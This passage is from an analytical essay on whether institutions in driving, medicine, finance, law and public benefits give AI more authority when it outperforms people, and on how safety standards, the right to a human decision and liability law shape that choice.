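A survey that found more trust among riders than among other people would not prove that riding increases trust, because riders choose to ride. The USC survey found that younger people and graduates were more likely to do so. Dallas's interest list could allow a better test, because everyone on it wanted to ride but some got in months before others. If Waymo let people in more or less at random, a researcher could compare trust among those who had been riding since spring with trust among those still waiting in July.

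People still seem to worry about self-driving taxis after the taxis arrive in their city. Waymo operates in several Texas cities, and a poll described in *Poll* (Ardary, 2026) found that Texans support self-driving vehicles but want stronger safety standards and more accountability from the companies. That is consistent with people trusting the cars more than the companies that run them.

### Single crashes

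One crash can stop a service. On October 2, 2023, a human driver in San Francisco hit a woman and threw her into the path of a robotaxi run by Cruise, which General Motors controlled. The robotaxi hit her, stopped, and then dragged her about 20 feet while trying to pull over. Later that month, California's Department of Motor Vehicles suspended Cruise's driverless permits, saying that the cars were not safe for the public and that the company had misrepresented safety information. Cruise stopped its driverless service nationwide, and General Motors gave up on robotaxis at the end of 2024.

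One crash is weak evidence about a fleet's crash rate. On the San Francisco streets that Waymo uses, human drivers have a crash with a serious injury or worse about every 2.6 million miles, so a fleet that was equally safe would also have one before long. But the dragging revealed a specific fault that every Cruise car might share, and the dispute over information gave the regulator reason to doubt everything else the company had told it. A regulator can reasonably stop a service for either reason without knowing its crash rate.

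Two crashes in the summer of 2026 also began with a human driver, but did not have the same effect. One was the death in Dallas. The other was in Los Angeles in July. ABC7 San Francisco's *Woman critically injured in 2-car crash involving Waymo vehicle in Southern California* (2026) reports Waymo's account that a car hit a pedestrian pushing a cart, then swerved into the opposite lane and hit a Waymo. A local news site headlined its story *Waymo Critically Injures Driver in Crash* (2026), although the police were still investigating. Waymo's rides in California reached their record two months later.

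Readers will see many more such headlines even if the cars stay as safe as they are now. If Waymo reaches 20,000 cars and each drives as far as today's, the fleet will cover about 20 million miles a week. At its current crash rates, it would have about 13 injury crashes a week and a serious one roughly every month. Human drivers covering the same distance would have about 75 injury crashes and four serious ones a week, but few of those would make the news.

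## AI that decides without review in medicine, finance and law

Waymo's cars are much safer than human drivers and operate without a human at the wheel. But in medicine, finance and law, the AI systems with the largest measured advantage over people mostly give advice, while much simpler software declines card payments, grants loans and demands repayment of state benefits without a person deciding each case.

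### Diagnosing difficult cases

In October 2026 Microsoft published a study in *Science* of MAI-DxO, a system in which several AI models work like a panel of doctors, proposing diagnoses, choosing tests and challenging one another. The system and a group of general physicians worked through simulated cases, asking questions and ordering tests before giving a diagnosis. According to Microsoft AI's *Building Medical Superintelligence* (2026), the AI solved 83% of very hard cases from the *New England Journal of Medicine*, compared with 36% for physicians who could use reference materials. On more typical emergency cases, the AI scored 80% and the physicians 47%. Physicians without reference materials solved 22% of the 304 hard cases, according to 박 (2026), in *의사보다 낫네"…MS, 의학 진단 도구 'MAI-DxO' 공개*.

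Revell (2026), in *Microsoft says its AI tool outperforms generalist doctors in complex diagnoses*, described the AI as more than twice as accurate as the physicians. That figure compares correct answers. The AI's advantage is larger when measured by errors, as in safety figures for cars.

| Cases | Physicians' errors per 100 | AI's errors per 100 | Reduction | Times fewer errors |
|---|---|---|---|---|
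| Very hard, physicians with references | 64 | 17 | 73% | 3.8 |
| Very hard, physicians without references | 78 | 17 | 78% | 4.6 |
| More typical emergency cases | 53 | 20 | 62% | 2.7 |

On the hard cases, MAI-DxO's advantage is close to the four to five times that Liu's survey respondents seemed to want from self-driving cars. Yet no hospital lets it diagnose patients alone, and for good reasons.

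The study compares the AI with the doctor a patient sees first, who would normally refer a case this hard to someone else. 박 reports TechCrunch's objection that specialists or teams handle such cases in real hospitals. The cases are also unusual, because medical journals print cases that doctors can learn from. Most people who visit a doctor have something common or nothing serious, and a system that is good at rare diseases could harm them by ordering tests they don't need.

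Doctors also can't examine a simulated patient, so in the test they can't use what they might notice from how someone walks or breathes. EconoTimes' *Microsoft AI Diagnostic System Scores 83% on Complex Case Benchmark* (2026) points out that the simulation did not show what would have happened to patients. Microsoft has arranged a study with real patients at Beth Israel Deaconess Medical Center in Boston, which should help with that.

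Michigan Public's *In real-world test, an AI model did better than doctors* (2026) describes how researchers at Harvard Medical School and Beth Israel graded an AI model's diagnoses of real emergency cases at three points, from the patient's arrival in the emergency room to admission to the hospital. The model matched and often outperformed the doctors. The model, a preview version of OpenAI's o1, was already old when the study appeared in April 2026, so current models would probably do better. But Smithsonian Magazine notes that it worked only from written records. Doctors and nurses had already decided what to ask, measure and write down, and an AI working alone would have to do that too.

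### Medical systems that act alone

The medical AI with the longest record of acting alone is IDx-DR, which the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) authorised in April 2018. It checks only for diabetic retinopathy, a disease of the retina that can blind people with diabetes. Staff in an ordinary clinic photograph the patient's eyes. Without a doctor reading the photographs, the software either refers the patient to an eye doctor or recommends another test in a year.

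In *Pivotal trial of an autonomous AI-based diagnostic system*, Abràmoff and colleagues (2018) tested 900 people with diabetes using software that detects diabetic eye disease without a doctor's review. The developers and the FDA had agreed in advance that it must catch more than 85% of the patients with disease and clear more than 82.5% of those without. It caught 87.2% and cleared 90.7%. The FDA therefore judged the software against a fixed standard rather than by how much better it was than a doctor. That standard was still higher than many doctors reach. Abràmoff and colleagues cite older studies, of different patients, in which eye doctors examining patients in person caught between 33% and 73% of cases.

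For many patients, the alternative to an AI eye examination is no examination at all. In ACCESS, a randomised trial of 164 young people with diabetes (Wolf et al., 2024), everyone offered the AI examination during a clinic visit completed it, while only 22% of those referred to an eye doctor went within six months. An AI somewhat worse than an eye doctor would still have found more disease.

Clinics have still been slow to adopt AI that screens for diabetic eye disease without a doctor's review. *Characterizing the Clinical Adoption of Medical AI Devices through U.S. Insurance Claims* (Wu et al., 2023) found about 15,000 claims for this screening in a large national database between 2018 and mid-2023. About 38 million Americans have diabetes, and doctors advise most of them to have their eyes checked every year or two. The database doesn't cover everyone, and use has probably grown since,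 but accuracy can hardly explain so large a gap. Clinics had to buy a camera, and they had no billing code for the service until 2021.

AI has even narrower authority in reading scans. In 2022 the Lithuanian company Oxipit got European certification for ChestLink, which reports on chest X-rays without a radiologist, but only when it is highly confident that nothing is wrong. It sends every other X-ray to a person. In Sweden, two radiologists normally read each mammogram. In MASAI, a Swedish trial with 80,000 women, an AI scored each mammogram and decided whether one or two radiologists would read it. Most went to one. Lång and colleagues (2023) reported 44% less reading work and 244 cancers found, compared with 203 in the group with two readers.

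The eye software and ChestLink both decide alone only when the result is reassuring. If they flag possible disease, a doctor takes over. This means fewer patients get unnecessary treatment because of an AI's mistake, but nobody checks for the AI's most dangerous mistake, which is telling a sick person that they are well.

### Prescriptions in Utah

Utah has gone further than any other American state toward letting AI make treatment decisions. Its Office of AI Policy can suspend a state rule for one company and one product for up to a year, with at most two extensions. The agency that regulates the profession, usually the Division of Professional Licensing, must also sign, according to the office's *Frequently Asked Questions*.

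The first medical agreement was with Doctronic, whose AI renews prescriptions that a doctor has already written. According to *Utah’s Experiment With AI-Driven Prescription Renewals* (2026), it can renew 192 drugs for conditions such as high blood pressure, diabetes and depression. The AI can't start a new drug, change a dose or renew controlled substances. In the first phase, a doctor reviews each renewal before it reaches the pharmacist. In the second, the AI may send renewals straight to the pharmacist, and the company checks a 10% sample afterwards.

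Only the second phase would be delegation, and Doctronic had not reached it as of August 2026. Fierce Healthcare's *Inside Doctronic's AI prescription refill pilot program in Utah* gives results from the first five months. The AI recommended renewal in 72% of cases, and the first doctor to review a renewal agreed 91% of the time. If the first doctor wanted more information, a second doctor reviewed the case, and one or the other agreed in 97% of cases. The AI passed the other 28% to a doctor, and doctors thought it had been too cautious in 31% of those cases.

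For every 100 requests, the AI proposed about two renewals that neither doctor accepted and held back about nine that it could have approved. The sample was small and Doctronic's own doctors reviewed the cases, so Utah has started an independent evaluation. About three months in, the state had heard of no serious safety incidents, according to the Utah Office of AI Policy's *Doctronic AI Regulatory Mitigation Agreement*, but had no robust evidence of benefit.

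According to slides from the State of Utah, doctors agree with Doctronic's AI as often as they agree with one another. In Utah's second pilot, Legion Health's AI also renews prescriptions, and the Utah Office of AI Policy requires doctors to agree with it on more than 98% of its first 250 requests and more than 99% of the next 1,000. That allows at most four disagreements in the first 250. If two doctors disagree about 9% of the time, a human doctor in Legion's place would have about 22. Doctronic's 97%, which needed two reviewers, would also fall short. Legion's drugs and its way of counting agreement may differ from Doctronic's, but on these numbers the state requires more consistency from Legion's AI than doctors show.

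Even so, 250 cases provide little evidence about rare disasters. If one renewal in 1,000 were dangerous, there would be a 78% chance of seeing none in the first 250 requests and a 29% chance of seeing none in all 1,250. The state's list of drugs offers better protection because it leaves out the most dangerous ones.

The Utah Medical Licensing Board (2026) wrote in April that it had learned of the Doctronic agreement only after it was made, and called for an immediate suspension. The Utah Department of Commerce (2026) replied that a licensed physician was reviewing every refill, and kept the pilot going. The board and the Office of AI Policy have since set up a joint working group. The agreement now requires 250 prescriptions in each group of drugs, instead of 250 in total, before that group can move to the second phase, and the office still has to approve the move. The state also removed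 two drugs from the list.

Vaidya (2026) reports in *Utah approves slew of health AI pilots for drug management, women’s health* that in October 2026 Utah approved three more pilots that could eventually provide care plans and medicines without human review. That month the state also let an AI issue initial prescriptions. Bruce (2026), in *Utah approves 1st AI pilot to issue initial prescriptions*, describes this service from Nolla Health, which treats acne from $4.99 a month and has three stages of physician review. It may prescribe only approved creams and other skin treatments for mild cases, and patients can usually stop a mistakenly prescribed acne cream easily.

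### Patients who ask a chatbot

Far more people rely on AI with no doctor involved than any of these programs reach. *From Diagnoses to Treatments, Why Americans Use AI Chatbots for Health* (Kikuchi, Pasquini and Yam, 2026) reports that 34% of American adults use chatbots for at least one health purpose. A quarter of adults use them to find out what is causing symptoms, and 15%, about 40 million people, use them to help decide whether to see a doctor. According to Good Morning America, a survey by the health research organisation KFF found that 29% of Americans used AI for health advice at least monthly in 2026, up from 17% in 2024.

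Kikuchi and colleagues also found that 21% of adults who are more concerned than excited about AI use chatbots for health, compared with 60% of those who are more excited.

A person who asks a chatbot for health advice and then stays home has not delegated the decision. But nobody with medical training reviews the advice, which makes it riskier in practice than much of what Utah calls autonomous. Twenty-two percent of adults use chatbots for health because chatbots are free or cheap, and 18% because they are uncomfortable talking about the subject. Some of these people would otherwise have asked nobody, so for them a chatbot doesn't need to be better than a doctor.

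Users also have little chance to find out how good a chatbot's health information is. Nearly all of them (95%) call the information at least somewhat helpful, and KFF found that 56% of users are confident they can tell what is true. But someone who stays home with an ache on a chatbot's advice will credit the chatbot if the ache was harmless and would have gone away anyway, and will also credit it for a while if the cause is a slow-growing cancer.

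### Payments, loans and trades

In finance, banks routinely delegate decisions to software, and most customers never notice. Visa reported processing about 234 billion payments in its 2024 fiscal year, or more than 7,000 a second. Software at the customer's bank approves or declines each one before the customer has put the card away. No bank could employ enough people to do this, so nobody asks how much better the software is than a human reviewer. A wrong refusal causes a minute's embarrassment in a shop, and the bank usually refunds a fraudulent payment.

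Lenders have gone nearly as far with small loans. Upstart, an American company whose AI approves personal loans for banks, said that about nine in ten of its loans in 2024 were fully automated, with no one at the company involved from the first request to the payout. The car lender that Jansen and colleagues studied also let its algorithm decide alone before it knew how the loans would turn out.

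Trading firms also choose their own software and bear most of the losses it causes. On August 1, 2012, Knight Capital, a large American trading firm, installed new software on its servers but missed one of them. Old code on that server began sending orders without tracking which ones had already gone through. In about 45 minutes, it sent more than 4 million orders while trying to fill 212 from customers. The US Securities and Exchange Commission put the loss at more than $460 million. The exchange cancelled trades in only six stocks. Knight needed a rescue within days and soon merged with another firm.

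Knight's staff saw that something was wrong but could not find the cause in time. A human trader making the same mistake would have repeated it only a few times before someone noticed. Firms delegate trading for speed, but speed also makes an error more expensive, so an average error rate is a poor guide to whether delegation is safe.

AI agents now make some payments and trades too. In September 2025 Google introduced the Agent Payments Protocol, a standard that lets a buyer sign an instruction in advance, with limits on things like price, so that an agent can buy while the buyer is away. These limits cap the loss from one mistake but don't ensure that the agent buys well. In *Magentic Marketplace* (2025), Microsoft researchers had AI agents shop in a simulated market. Every model they tested strongly favoured the first offer it received, so sellers gained 10 to 30 times as much from replying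 quickly as from offering something better.

In October 2025, the research company Nof1 gave six AI models $10,000 of real money each and let them trade cryptocurrency derivatives without human approval. After two and a half weeks, two had made money and four had lost between about 30% and 63%. One short run in a volatile market is very little evidence of skill, and newer models may behave differently. But the trial does show how easily people can give an agent control of money before anyone has measured how well it trades.

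### Automated advice on investments

Robo-advisers, which choose and rebalance a customer's investments automatically, come closer to the choice that most people face, because customers pick them and can leave. *The Promises and Pitfalls of Robo-Advising* (D'Acunto, Prabhala and Rossi, 2019) studied a tool that rebalanced investors' portfolios. People who had held fewer than five stocks became better diversified and earned better returns, while those who had held more than ten traded more and did no better. In both groups, the tool reduced common mistakes such as chasing recent winners. The comparison is with the investor's own past behaviour, so the advantage is large for a poor investor and close to zero for a good one.

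Laboratory evidence on whether people avoid such systems is mixed, but an investing experiment found no aversion. In *Algorithm aversion in delegated investing*, Germann and Merkle (2023) let young adults tie their earnings to either a human fund manager or an algorithm. Participants cared about returns but had no strong preference about whether the human or the algorithm earned them. They also did not lose confidence in the algorithm faster than in the human after mistakes, whereas Dietvorst and colleagues found that people did so with forecasts about students.

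One reason for the difference could be that people expect investments to lose money sometimes, so a bad month doesn't look like an error. Germann and Merkle also found that participants could not tell skill from luck, which is even harder for real investors. Suppose an automated portfolio earns one percentage point a year more than a human adviser's, and the gap between them swings by about 5 points from year to year. After *n* years, chance still moves the average gap by about 5/√*n* points, so it takes about 100 years before the true gap is twice the noise. Investors therefore learn almost nothing about which adviser is better from seeing their balance every day.

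So it isn't surprising that people choose for other reasons. In *Human Financial Advice in the Age of Automation*, Greig, Ramadorai and colleagues studied a large American service that combines automated portfolios with human advisers, and found that the advisers helped attract and keep clients. Clients let software run the portfolio but want someone to talk to when the market falls. In the earlier model, this desire raises *k*, and a firm can satisfy it without giving the adviser any say over the investments. Similarly, Dietvorst found that people accept an algorithm much more readily when they can change its answer even slightly.

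### Arbitration that both sides choose

Arbitration is a private alternative to court in which both sides of a dispute agree to accept a neutral person's decision, called an award. In November 2025, the American Arbitration Association and its international division launched an AI arbitrator for construction disputes between two parties who submit only documents (AAA-ICDR, 2025). They had trained it on more than 1,500 earlier construction awards, according to Mayer Brown (2025).

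The system does less than its name suggests. The AI summarises each side's case, the parties check the summary, and the AI then drafts an award. A human arbitrator reviews, revises and finalises it, according to Faegre Drinker. The law firm Troutman Pepper Locke describes the system as "a supervised workflow" and not a robot judge. The AI is advising if the arbitrator reworks its drafts, but if the arbitrator signs most of them unchanged, the arrangement is close to delegation. The parties could not tell from the award which had happened.

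A Canadian court set aside an arbitral award because of overreliance on AI, according to Law360's *AI Use In Arbitration Faces Red-Line Questions*. The decision left open how much reliance is too much and how anyone would detect it without an obvious sign such as an invented case. The problem there was that the parties had not agreed to the reliance. The American scheme avoids this by requiring both sides to choose the AI. If either refuses, a human arbitrator decides the case as usual.

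The association says that early tests resolved cases 20% to 25% faster and cut costs by at least 35%, but these figures don't measure accuracy. For two companies arguing over a modest unpaid invoice, the required advantage in accuracy could be negative, because a slightly more reliable human arbitrator may cost more than the extra reliability is worth. Both sides also know that the AI could rule against them, so neither has an obvious reason to prefer a biased system. Faegre Drinker reports that the association expected to extend the tool in 2026 to other subjects and larger sums, where accepting less accuracy to save money is less attractive.

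The American Arbitration Association's *Trust in Legal AI Grows with Experience* (2026), a survey conducted with the legal research company Jus Mundi, found that arbitration professionals who regularly use AI trust it significantly more than those who don't. People who trusted AI were more likely to start using it, so the survey doesn't show that using AI increases trust.

Ordinary courts have delegated less. In Germany, a Stuttgart court uses a system called OLGA to sort lawsuits over diesel emissions, and a Frankfurt court uses one called Frauke to propose standard passages for judgments on delayed flights, but judges decide the cases. Estonia never built the robot judge often attributed to it, and its justice ministry publicly denied the story in 2022.

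### Benefits and debts

Government offices have delegated more decisions to automated systems than courts have, and the people affected usually had no choice. The Swedish National Audit Office (2020) found that automating decisions on parental benefit, income tax and learner driver permits had made them more efficient and more uniform, but that the agencies checked the results too little.

Australia's Robodebt scheme, which ran from 2015 to 2019, shows how badly automated decisions without review can go. The government wanted to recover benefits from people who had earned more than they reported. Benefits depend on income in each fortnight, but the tax office holds only yearly totals, so the system divided the yearly figure by 26. For example, someone might earn A$2,000 a fortnight for half a year, lose their job, and then correctly report no income while on benefits. Their yearly income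 of A$26,000 averages A$1,000 a fortnight, so the system would treat them as having hidden A$1,000 in every fortnight of unemployment and send them a debt notice.

Before the scheme, officers had checked such discrepancies with employers, which was slow and expensive. Robodebt made people who received a letter disprove the debt themselves, often with payslips from years earlier. At its height, the department sent around 20,000 letters a week, about as many as it had once handled in a year. The government unlawfully claimed more than A$1.7 billion from over 400,000 people and later had to refund them. The Royal Commission that investigated the scheme called it "crude and cruel" in its 2023 report.

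The software did only simple arithmetic, so avoiding this did not require better AI. A test on a few hundred past cases would have exposed the error. But the government introduced the scheme to save money, and nobody had to show that it was more accurate than the officers it replaced.

Michigan allows a rough comparison between automated decisions and those with a person involved. From October 2013 to August 2015, the state used a system called MiDAS to look for fraud in claims for unemployment benefits. *Michigan's MiDAS Unemployment System* (Charette, 2018) reports that a later state review found errors in roughly 85% of the 40,000 or so accusations the software made alone, and in 44% of the 22,600 or so in which a person had some part. The cases may have differed, and the error rate with a person involved was still too high for that involvement to be much of a safeguard. Some of the accused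 lost wages or tax refunds to pay penalties, and some went bankrupt.

### Does a larger advantage bring more authority?

| Use | Measured advantage over people | Authority |
|---|---|---|
| Very hard diagnoses (Microsoft AI) | 73% fewer errors than generalists, in simulation | None |
| Diabetic eye screening | Missed a fifth to a half as many cases as eye doctors in older studies | Clears patients alone |
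| Prescription renewals (Fierce Healthcare) | None shown | Recommends, and a doctor reviews |
| Car loans (Jansen and colleagues) | 6.8% fewer defaults | Decides alone |
| Construction arbitration (Faegre Drinker) | None measured, but 20% to 25% faster | Drafts the award |
| Benefit fraud in Michigan | Worse than cases with a person involved | Accused people alone |

In this table, AI systems with a larger advantage over humans do not consistently have more authority. The system with the best-documented large advantage has none, and the one with the worst record had complete authority for almost two years. Six well-known uses cannot establish a correlation, and some of the advantages come from simulations or old studies. But these two clear exceptions, in opposite directions, are enough to rule out a simple rule that institutions delegate once AI is better by some fixed amount.

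The fields differ in other ways that seem to matter more.

| | Medicine | Finance | Law and public benefits |
|---|---|---|---|
| Can an error be undone? | Often not | Usually, with money, though trades mostly stand | On paper, but often after years |
| How soon does it show? | Weeks to years | Seconds for a bad trade, months for a bad loan, decades for poor investment advice | Often only if the person appeals |
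| How large is one loss? | Up to a life | A few dollars to a whole firm | A disputed invoice, or a household's savings |
| Who chooses the AI? | Regulators and clinics, except for chatbots | The firm, or the investor | Both parties in arbitration, the agency in benefits |

Reversible errors and quick feedback explain much of the delegation to AI in finance. A bank can let software refuse a payment because the customer can call and try again, and a lender can give an algorithm a larger share of decisions as repayments come in. The same factors also explain Utah's caution. Its Office of AI Policy says it is less willing to test a use when a wrong answer does more harm and is harder to undo. It rules out no use permanently but wants more evidence as the risk rises. This is the nearest thing in any of the three fields to a public rule for how much better AI must be, though it gives no number.

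Reversibility doesn't explain why agencies delegated decisions about public benefits, where errors did lasting damage and surfaced slowly. The agency chose the system and kept the money it recovered, while the people who received the debt letters paid for the mistakes. A car lender that uses a bad algorithm loses its own money, but an agency can appear to be doing well until somebody wins in court. Knight Capital's managers learned about their error within the hour, while Robodebt went on for four years.

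In medicine, patients would gain from a better diagnosis, but regulators, hospitals and doctors decide whether AI may give one, and they would take the blame for a death it caused. They therefore lose little by requiring AI to be much better than doctors. Millions of patients who don't want to wait for approval already ask chatbots.

Institutions may also be testing AI in ways that can't reveal an advantage over people. Utah counts how often doctors agree with the AI, and an arbitration system trained on past awards learns to decide as past arbitrators did. Agreement can show that an AI is as good as a person, but not that it is better. If doctors make the wrong call on 5% of renewals, an AI that never made a mistake would agree with them only 95% of the time and fail Legion's 98% test, unless the doctors changed their minds when they saw its answer. The eye-screening trial avoided this problem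 by having specialists at a separate centre grade more detailed images of each patient's eyes, which gave the researchers a better standard for judging the software than a doctor's ordinary opinion.

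## Legal standards, liability and the right to a human decision

Legislatures and regulators also influence how much better than humans AI must be. Some of their rules set how well an AI system must perform before it may act alone, and others require a person to take part however accurate the system is. Liability law has a less direct effect by determining who pays after a mistake.

### Driving standards

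Britain has come closest to requiring by law that AI outperform people. Under the Automated Vehicles Act 2024, the transport secretary must publish safety principles that aim to make self-driving cars at least as safe as "careful and competent human drivers", and to make Britain's roads safer than they would be without the cars. In June 2026 the government published draft principles in *Automated vehicles* (2026), proposing the careful and competent driver as the minimum standard, although the Act would allow a higher one. The consultation closed on September 9. BIBA (2026), which represents insurance brokers, says the final principles should go to Parliament in 2027, so no car has had to meet them yet.

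A careful and competent driver is a higher standard than the average driver, because the average includes people who are drunk, tired or distracted. Suppose those people drive 10% of the miles and cause 40% of the crashes. Everyone else then causes 60% of the crashes over 90% of the miles, which is two thirds of the average rate. A car would need a third fewer crashes per mile than average just to match them.

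Those figures are invented, and the government has not put a number on its standard. Respondents suggested requiring a given percentage fewer collisions, or performance matching a top percentage of human drivers. The government replied that trial fleets are too small to produce statistically significant results, that police crash records are unreliable in some places, and that crash figures arrive only after it has authorized a car. It plans to assess the car's behavior instead, such as whether it anticipates hazards and obeys traffic rules. Under one draft principle, the cars should not disproportionately increase the risk to any group of road users, which would rule out a car like Bonnefon's that shifts danger onto cyclists.

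Some respondents thought the standard was too low for a machine. The British government answered that nobody had defined a higher one and that trying to define one would delay the safety benefits. Keeping the standard would also avoid making companies meet two standards, because a draft United Nations regulation that could take effect in early 2027 uses nearly the same wording.

The United States has no national standard for how well a car must drive itself. Federal standards cover equipment such as brakes and airbags, and manufacturers certify their own compliance. NHTSA can order a recall if it finds a defect that creates an unreasonable risk. States decide whether driverless cars may use their roads. California requires companies to get permits and certify that they have tested their cars and consider them safe. A 2025 Texas law requires them to certify, among other things, that the cars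 can obey traffic laws and stop safely if the system fails. Neither state specifies how much safer than a human driver a car must be.

Britain therefore wants to establish safety before release, when there is little evidence, while American regulators mostly step in afterwards. Waymo could build its safety record only because some states let it operate first.

### Medical devices

The US Food and Drug Administration asks whether a device is reasonably safe and effective for its intended use, and does not have to require that software outperform a doctor. It reviewed IDx-DR, which screens for diabetic eye disease, as a new type of device and set conditions for later ones like it. A later product can usually reach the market by showing that it is "substantially equivalent" to one already there, and the agency has cleared two competitors, EyeArt and AEYE-DS, in this way. Because these products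 are legally compared with an earlier device, the standard does not rise automatically if doctors improve.

The FDA also regulates software less strictly when the software has less authority. Under a 2016 law, some programs that advise doctors don't count as medical devices if the doctor can independently review the reasons for the advice. Programs that read medical images don't qualify. For other programs, a company can avoid FDA review by leaving the decision to a doctor, even if the software would do better alone.

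### Rules that require a person

The European Union's AI Act requires companies to design high-risk AI systems so that people can oversee them effectively. Under Article 14, the people overseeing a system must be able to understand its limits, watch for automation bias, disregard or reverse its output, and stop it. High-risk uses include assessing people's credit and deciding who gets public benefits. These rules were due to apply in August 2026. They will now apply from December 2, 2027 for stand-alone systems and from August 2, 2028 for AI built into products, according to *Artificial Intelligence*, a press release from the EU's diplomatic service (EEAS). The amendment delaying the rules took effect on July 27, according to The National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026).

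Article 14 of the EU AI Act requires that someone be able to intervene, but it does not require a person to decide each case. A bank could comply by having one trained employee supervise software that refuses loans.

Since 2018, Article 22 of the GDPR, the EU's data protection regulation, has given people the right "not to be subject to a decision based solely on automated processing" if the decision has legal or similarly significant effects. AK Europa (2026), which represents Austrian workers' interests in Brussels, describes this as a general ban with exceptions, for example when a contract makes the automated decision necessary or the person explicitly consents. Even then, the person can ask for a human to intervene and can contest the decision.

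In 2023 the EU's highest court ruled that SCHUFA, a German credit agency, was itself making an automated decision when it calculated a score that lenders relied on heavily. Lenders therefore can't avoid the EU's rule on automated decisions just by having an employee pass the score along.

Article 22 may still change. The European Commission has proposed making automated decisions easier, but EDRi's *Assessment of the first draft* (2026) reports that an early draft by the member states appeared to drop that change. The Council of the EU's *Digital rulebook* (2026) reports that the member states agreed their position on October 21. They must now negotiate a final text with the European Parliament, according to White's *EU member states finalize negotiating stance on Digital Omnibus*. The existing article applies until they finish.

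American credit law forbids discrimination and requires lenders to give rejected applicants the main reasons, but it lets software make the decision.

Several American states require human involvement when a health insurer refuses care. Since January 2025, California has allowed only a licensed doctor or other qualified professional to deny treatment as medically unnecessary. Since July 2026, Arizona has required a medical director to review each such denial personally. Texas and Maryland also restrict denials by software.

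These laws let insurers approve treatment automatically using an AI that is no more accurate than a human, but would not let even an error-free AI deny treatment automatically. This makes sense as a rule about who suffers from errors, though it is odd as a rule about accuracy. The insurer pays for a treatment it wrongly approves, but the patient is the one who goes without a treatment the insurer wrongly denies.

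### How liability changes the choice

An American doctor is usually liable for harm only if the care fell below what a competent colleague would have provided. *Potential Liability for Physicians Using Artificial Intelligence* (Price, Gerke and Cohen, 2019) applies this standard to doctors who get advice from AI.

| What the AI recommends | Doctor follows it, and it is wrong | Doctor ignores it, and it was right |
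|---|---|---|
| Standard care | Usually not liable | Liable |
| Unusual care | Liable | Usually not liable |

Doctors are legally safest following an AI when it recommends what most doctors would have done anyway. But an AI can improve on standard care only by sometimes recommending something else, and in those cases doctors are legally safer ignoring it.

Suppose a doctor treats 1,000 patients in the standard way and makes 50 harmful errors, each with a 2% chance of leading to a successful claim. The doctor can expect one successful claim. Following an AI that recommends unusual care would halve the harmful errors to 25, but each would have a 10% chance of leading to a successful claim because the doctor departed from normal practice. The expected number of claims would rise to 2.5. The AI would have to make fewer than 10 errors, over 80% fewer than the doctor, to lower the doctor's legal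 risk. Liability here has the same effect as setting λ, the extra weight people give to harm by machines in the earlier model, to 5.

A hospital usually pays malpractice claims against the doctors it employs, and patients can also sue it for choosing or maintaining an AI system badly. But a hospital can adopt the AI's recommendations as written policy. If other hospitals do the same, care that was once unusual becomes standard, and the extra legal risk of providing it disappears.

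Delegating a decision also carries less legal risk if the software company accepts liability. The AMA's policy is that developers of autonomous medical AI should be liable for its misdiagnoses, and the company behind IDx-DR has said it accepts that responsibility. A new EU directive treats software as a product, so people harmed by a defect won't have to prove that the maker was careless. It covers products that go on the market after December 9, 2026.

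Moving liability off the doctor can also lead to too much reliance on AI. Xiao (2026), in *Liability Sharing and Staffing in AI-Assisted Online Medical Consultation*, models an online clinic where doctors can either make their own diagnosis, which is right 95% of the time, or quickly approve the AI's, which is right 90% of the time. Making their own takes more effort, which Xiao values at 60, and each error costs 2,000. Doctors choose their own diagnosis only if

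share of the loss they bear > 60 / (2,000 × 0.05) = 60%

If each error cost 4,000, the threshold would be 30%. In the basic case, the clinic does best by making doctors bear 40% of the loss, so they keep approving the AI's diagnoses even though the AI is wrong twice as often as they are. The numbers are illustrative, and the model assumes the AI is worse than the doctor. If the two were equally accurate, doctors in the model would approve the AI's diagnosis whatever their share of the loss.

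Delegating driving to a car can shift the cost of crashes from drivers to the carmaker. Suppose customers who drive themselves have 100 crashes, which they or their insurers pay for. If a self-driving system prevents 80 of them, the carmaker may have to pay for the remaining 20, up from almost none, even though the harm has fallen by 80%. The system is still worth selling if customers will pay for it out of what they save on insurance. British law makes it easier for victims to get compensation by having the insurer pay them first and then recover the money from whoever was responsible.

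A carmaker can leave much of the liability with drivers by selling a system that they must supervise, but this does not protect it completely. In August 2025 a Florida jury found Tesla one-third responsible for a fatal crash that happened with Autopilot on, and the driver responsible for the rest. Tesla's share still came to more than $240 million, mostly in punitive damages.

Lenders bear the cost of their bad loans, and borrowers they wrongly refuse seldom sue. Lenders' main legal risk is discrimination claims. One program that decides every application can be easier to challenge than 100 loan officers, because a regulator can repeatedly run the same test applications through it. A lender worried about lawsuits might therefore keep its officers even if the program were fairer.

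Patients can sue a doctor for ignoring advice, but few people outside medicine can sue someone for not using an AI. A pedestrian hit by a careless driver can sue the driver for driving carelessly, but not for failing to take a Waymo. This difference in liability favors human decisions in every field, though it may disappear in medicine. Froomkin, Kerr and Pineau (2019) argued in *When AIs Outperform Doctors* that malpractice law will eventually require doctors to use an AI that is clearly better, and that hospitals might then lose the human skill needed to check it.

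### Whom people blame

Experiments with mock jurors suggest that ignoring correct advice may already be riskier than the law as written implies. In *Randomized Study of the Impact of AI on Perceived Legal Liability for Radiologists* (Bernstein, Sheppard and colleagues, 2025), participants judged a radiologist who had missed a brain bleed. About 56% sided with the patient when no AI was involved, 50% when an AI had also missed the bleed, and 73% when the AI had found it. If verdicts followed these figures, a radiologist who wanted only to avoid losing in court would have reason to follow an AI slightly worse than themselves. But when participants learned that the AI often raised false alarms, only about half sided with the patient, down from 73%.

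*When Does Physician Use of AI Increase Liability?* (Tobia, Nielsen and Stremitzer, 2021) reports an experiment in which 2,000 American adults also judged doctors more favorably for accepting an AI's recommendation of standard care than for rejecting it. When the AI recommended unusual care, doctors gained no similar benefit from rejecting it. Real jurors hear expert testimony and deliberate, so these studies are better evidence of first reactions than of verdicts.

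People are harsher on machines when the harm is physical. *Blaming automated vehicles in difficult situations* (Franklin, Awad and Lagnado, 2021) found that people blamed self-driving cars more than human drivers for the same mistakes, even in situations that are harder for machines. But when a person and a car share control and both make mistakes, people blame the car less than the person, according to *Drivers are blamed more than their automated cars when both make mistakes* (Awad, Levine and colleagues, 2020).

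A self-driving Uber test car killed a pedestrian in Arizona in 2018. Prosecutors did not charge Uber, and the operator who was supposed to be watching the road pleaded guilty to endangerment in 2023. The anthropologist Madeleine Elish calls a person in this position a "moral crumple zone" because they take the blame for a system they barely control.

Discrimination produces the opposite reaction. In *Algorithmic discrimination causes less moral outrage than human discrimination*, Bigman, Wilson and colleagues (2023) found that people were less outraged when an algorithm discriminated than when a person did, partly because they did not think the algorithm was prejudiced. Blame therefore discourages delegation in driving and surgery, but weaker outrage may encourage it in hiring and lending, where a company can blame its software.

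### Decisions for which no advantage is enough

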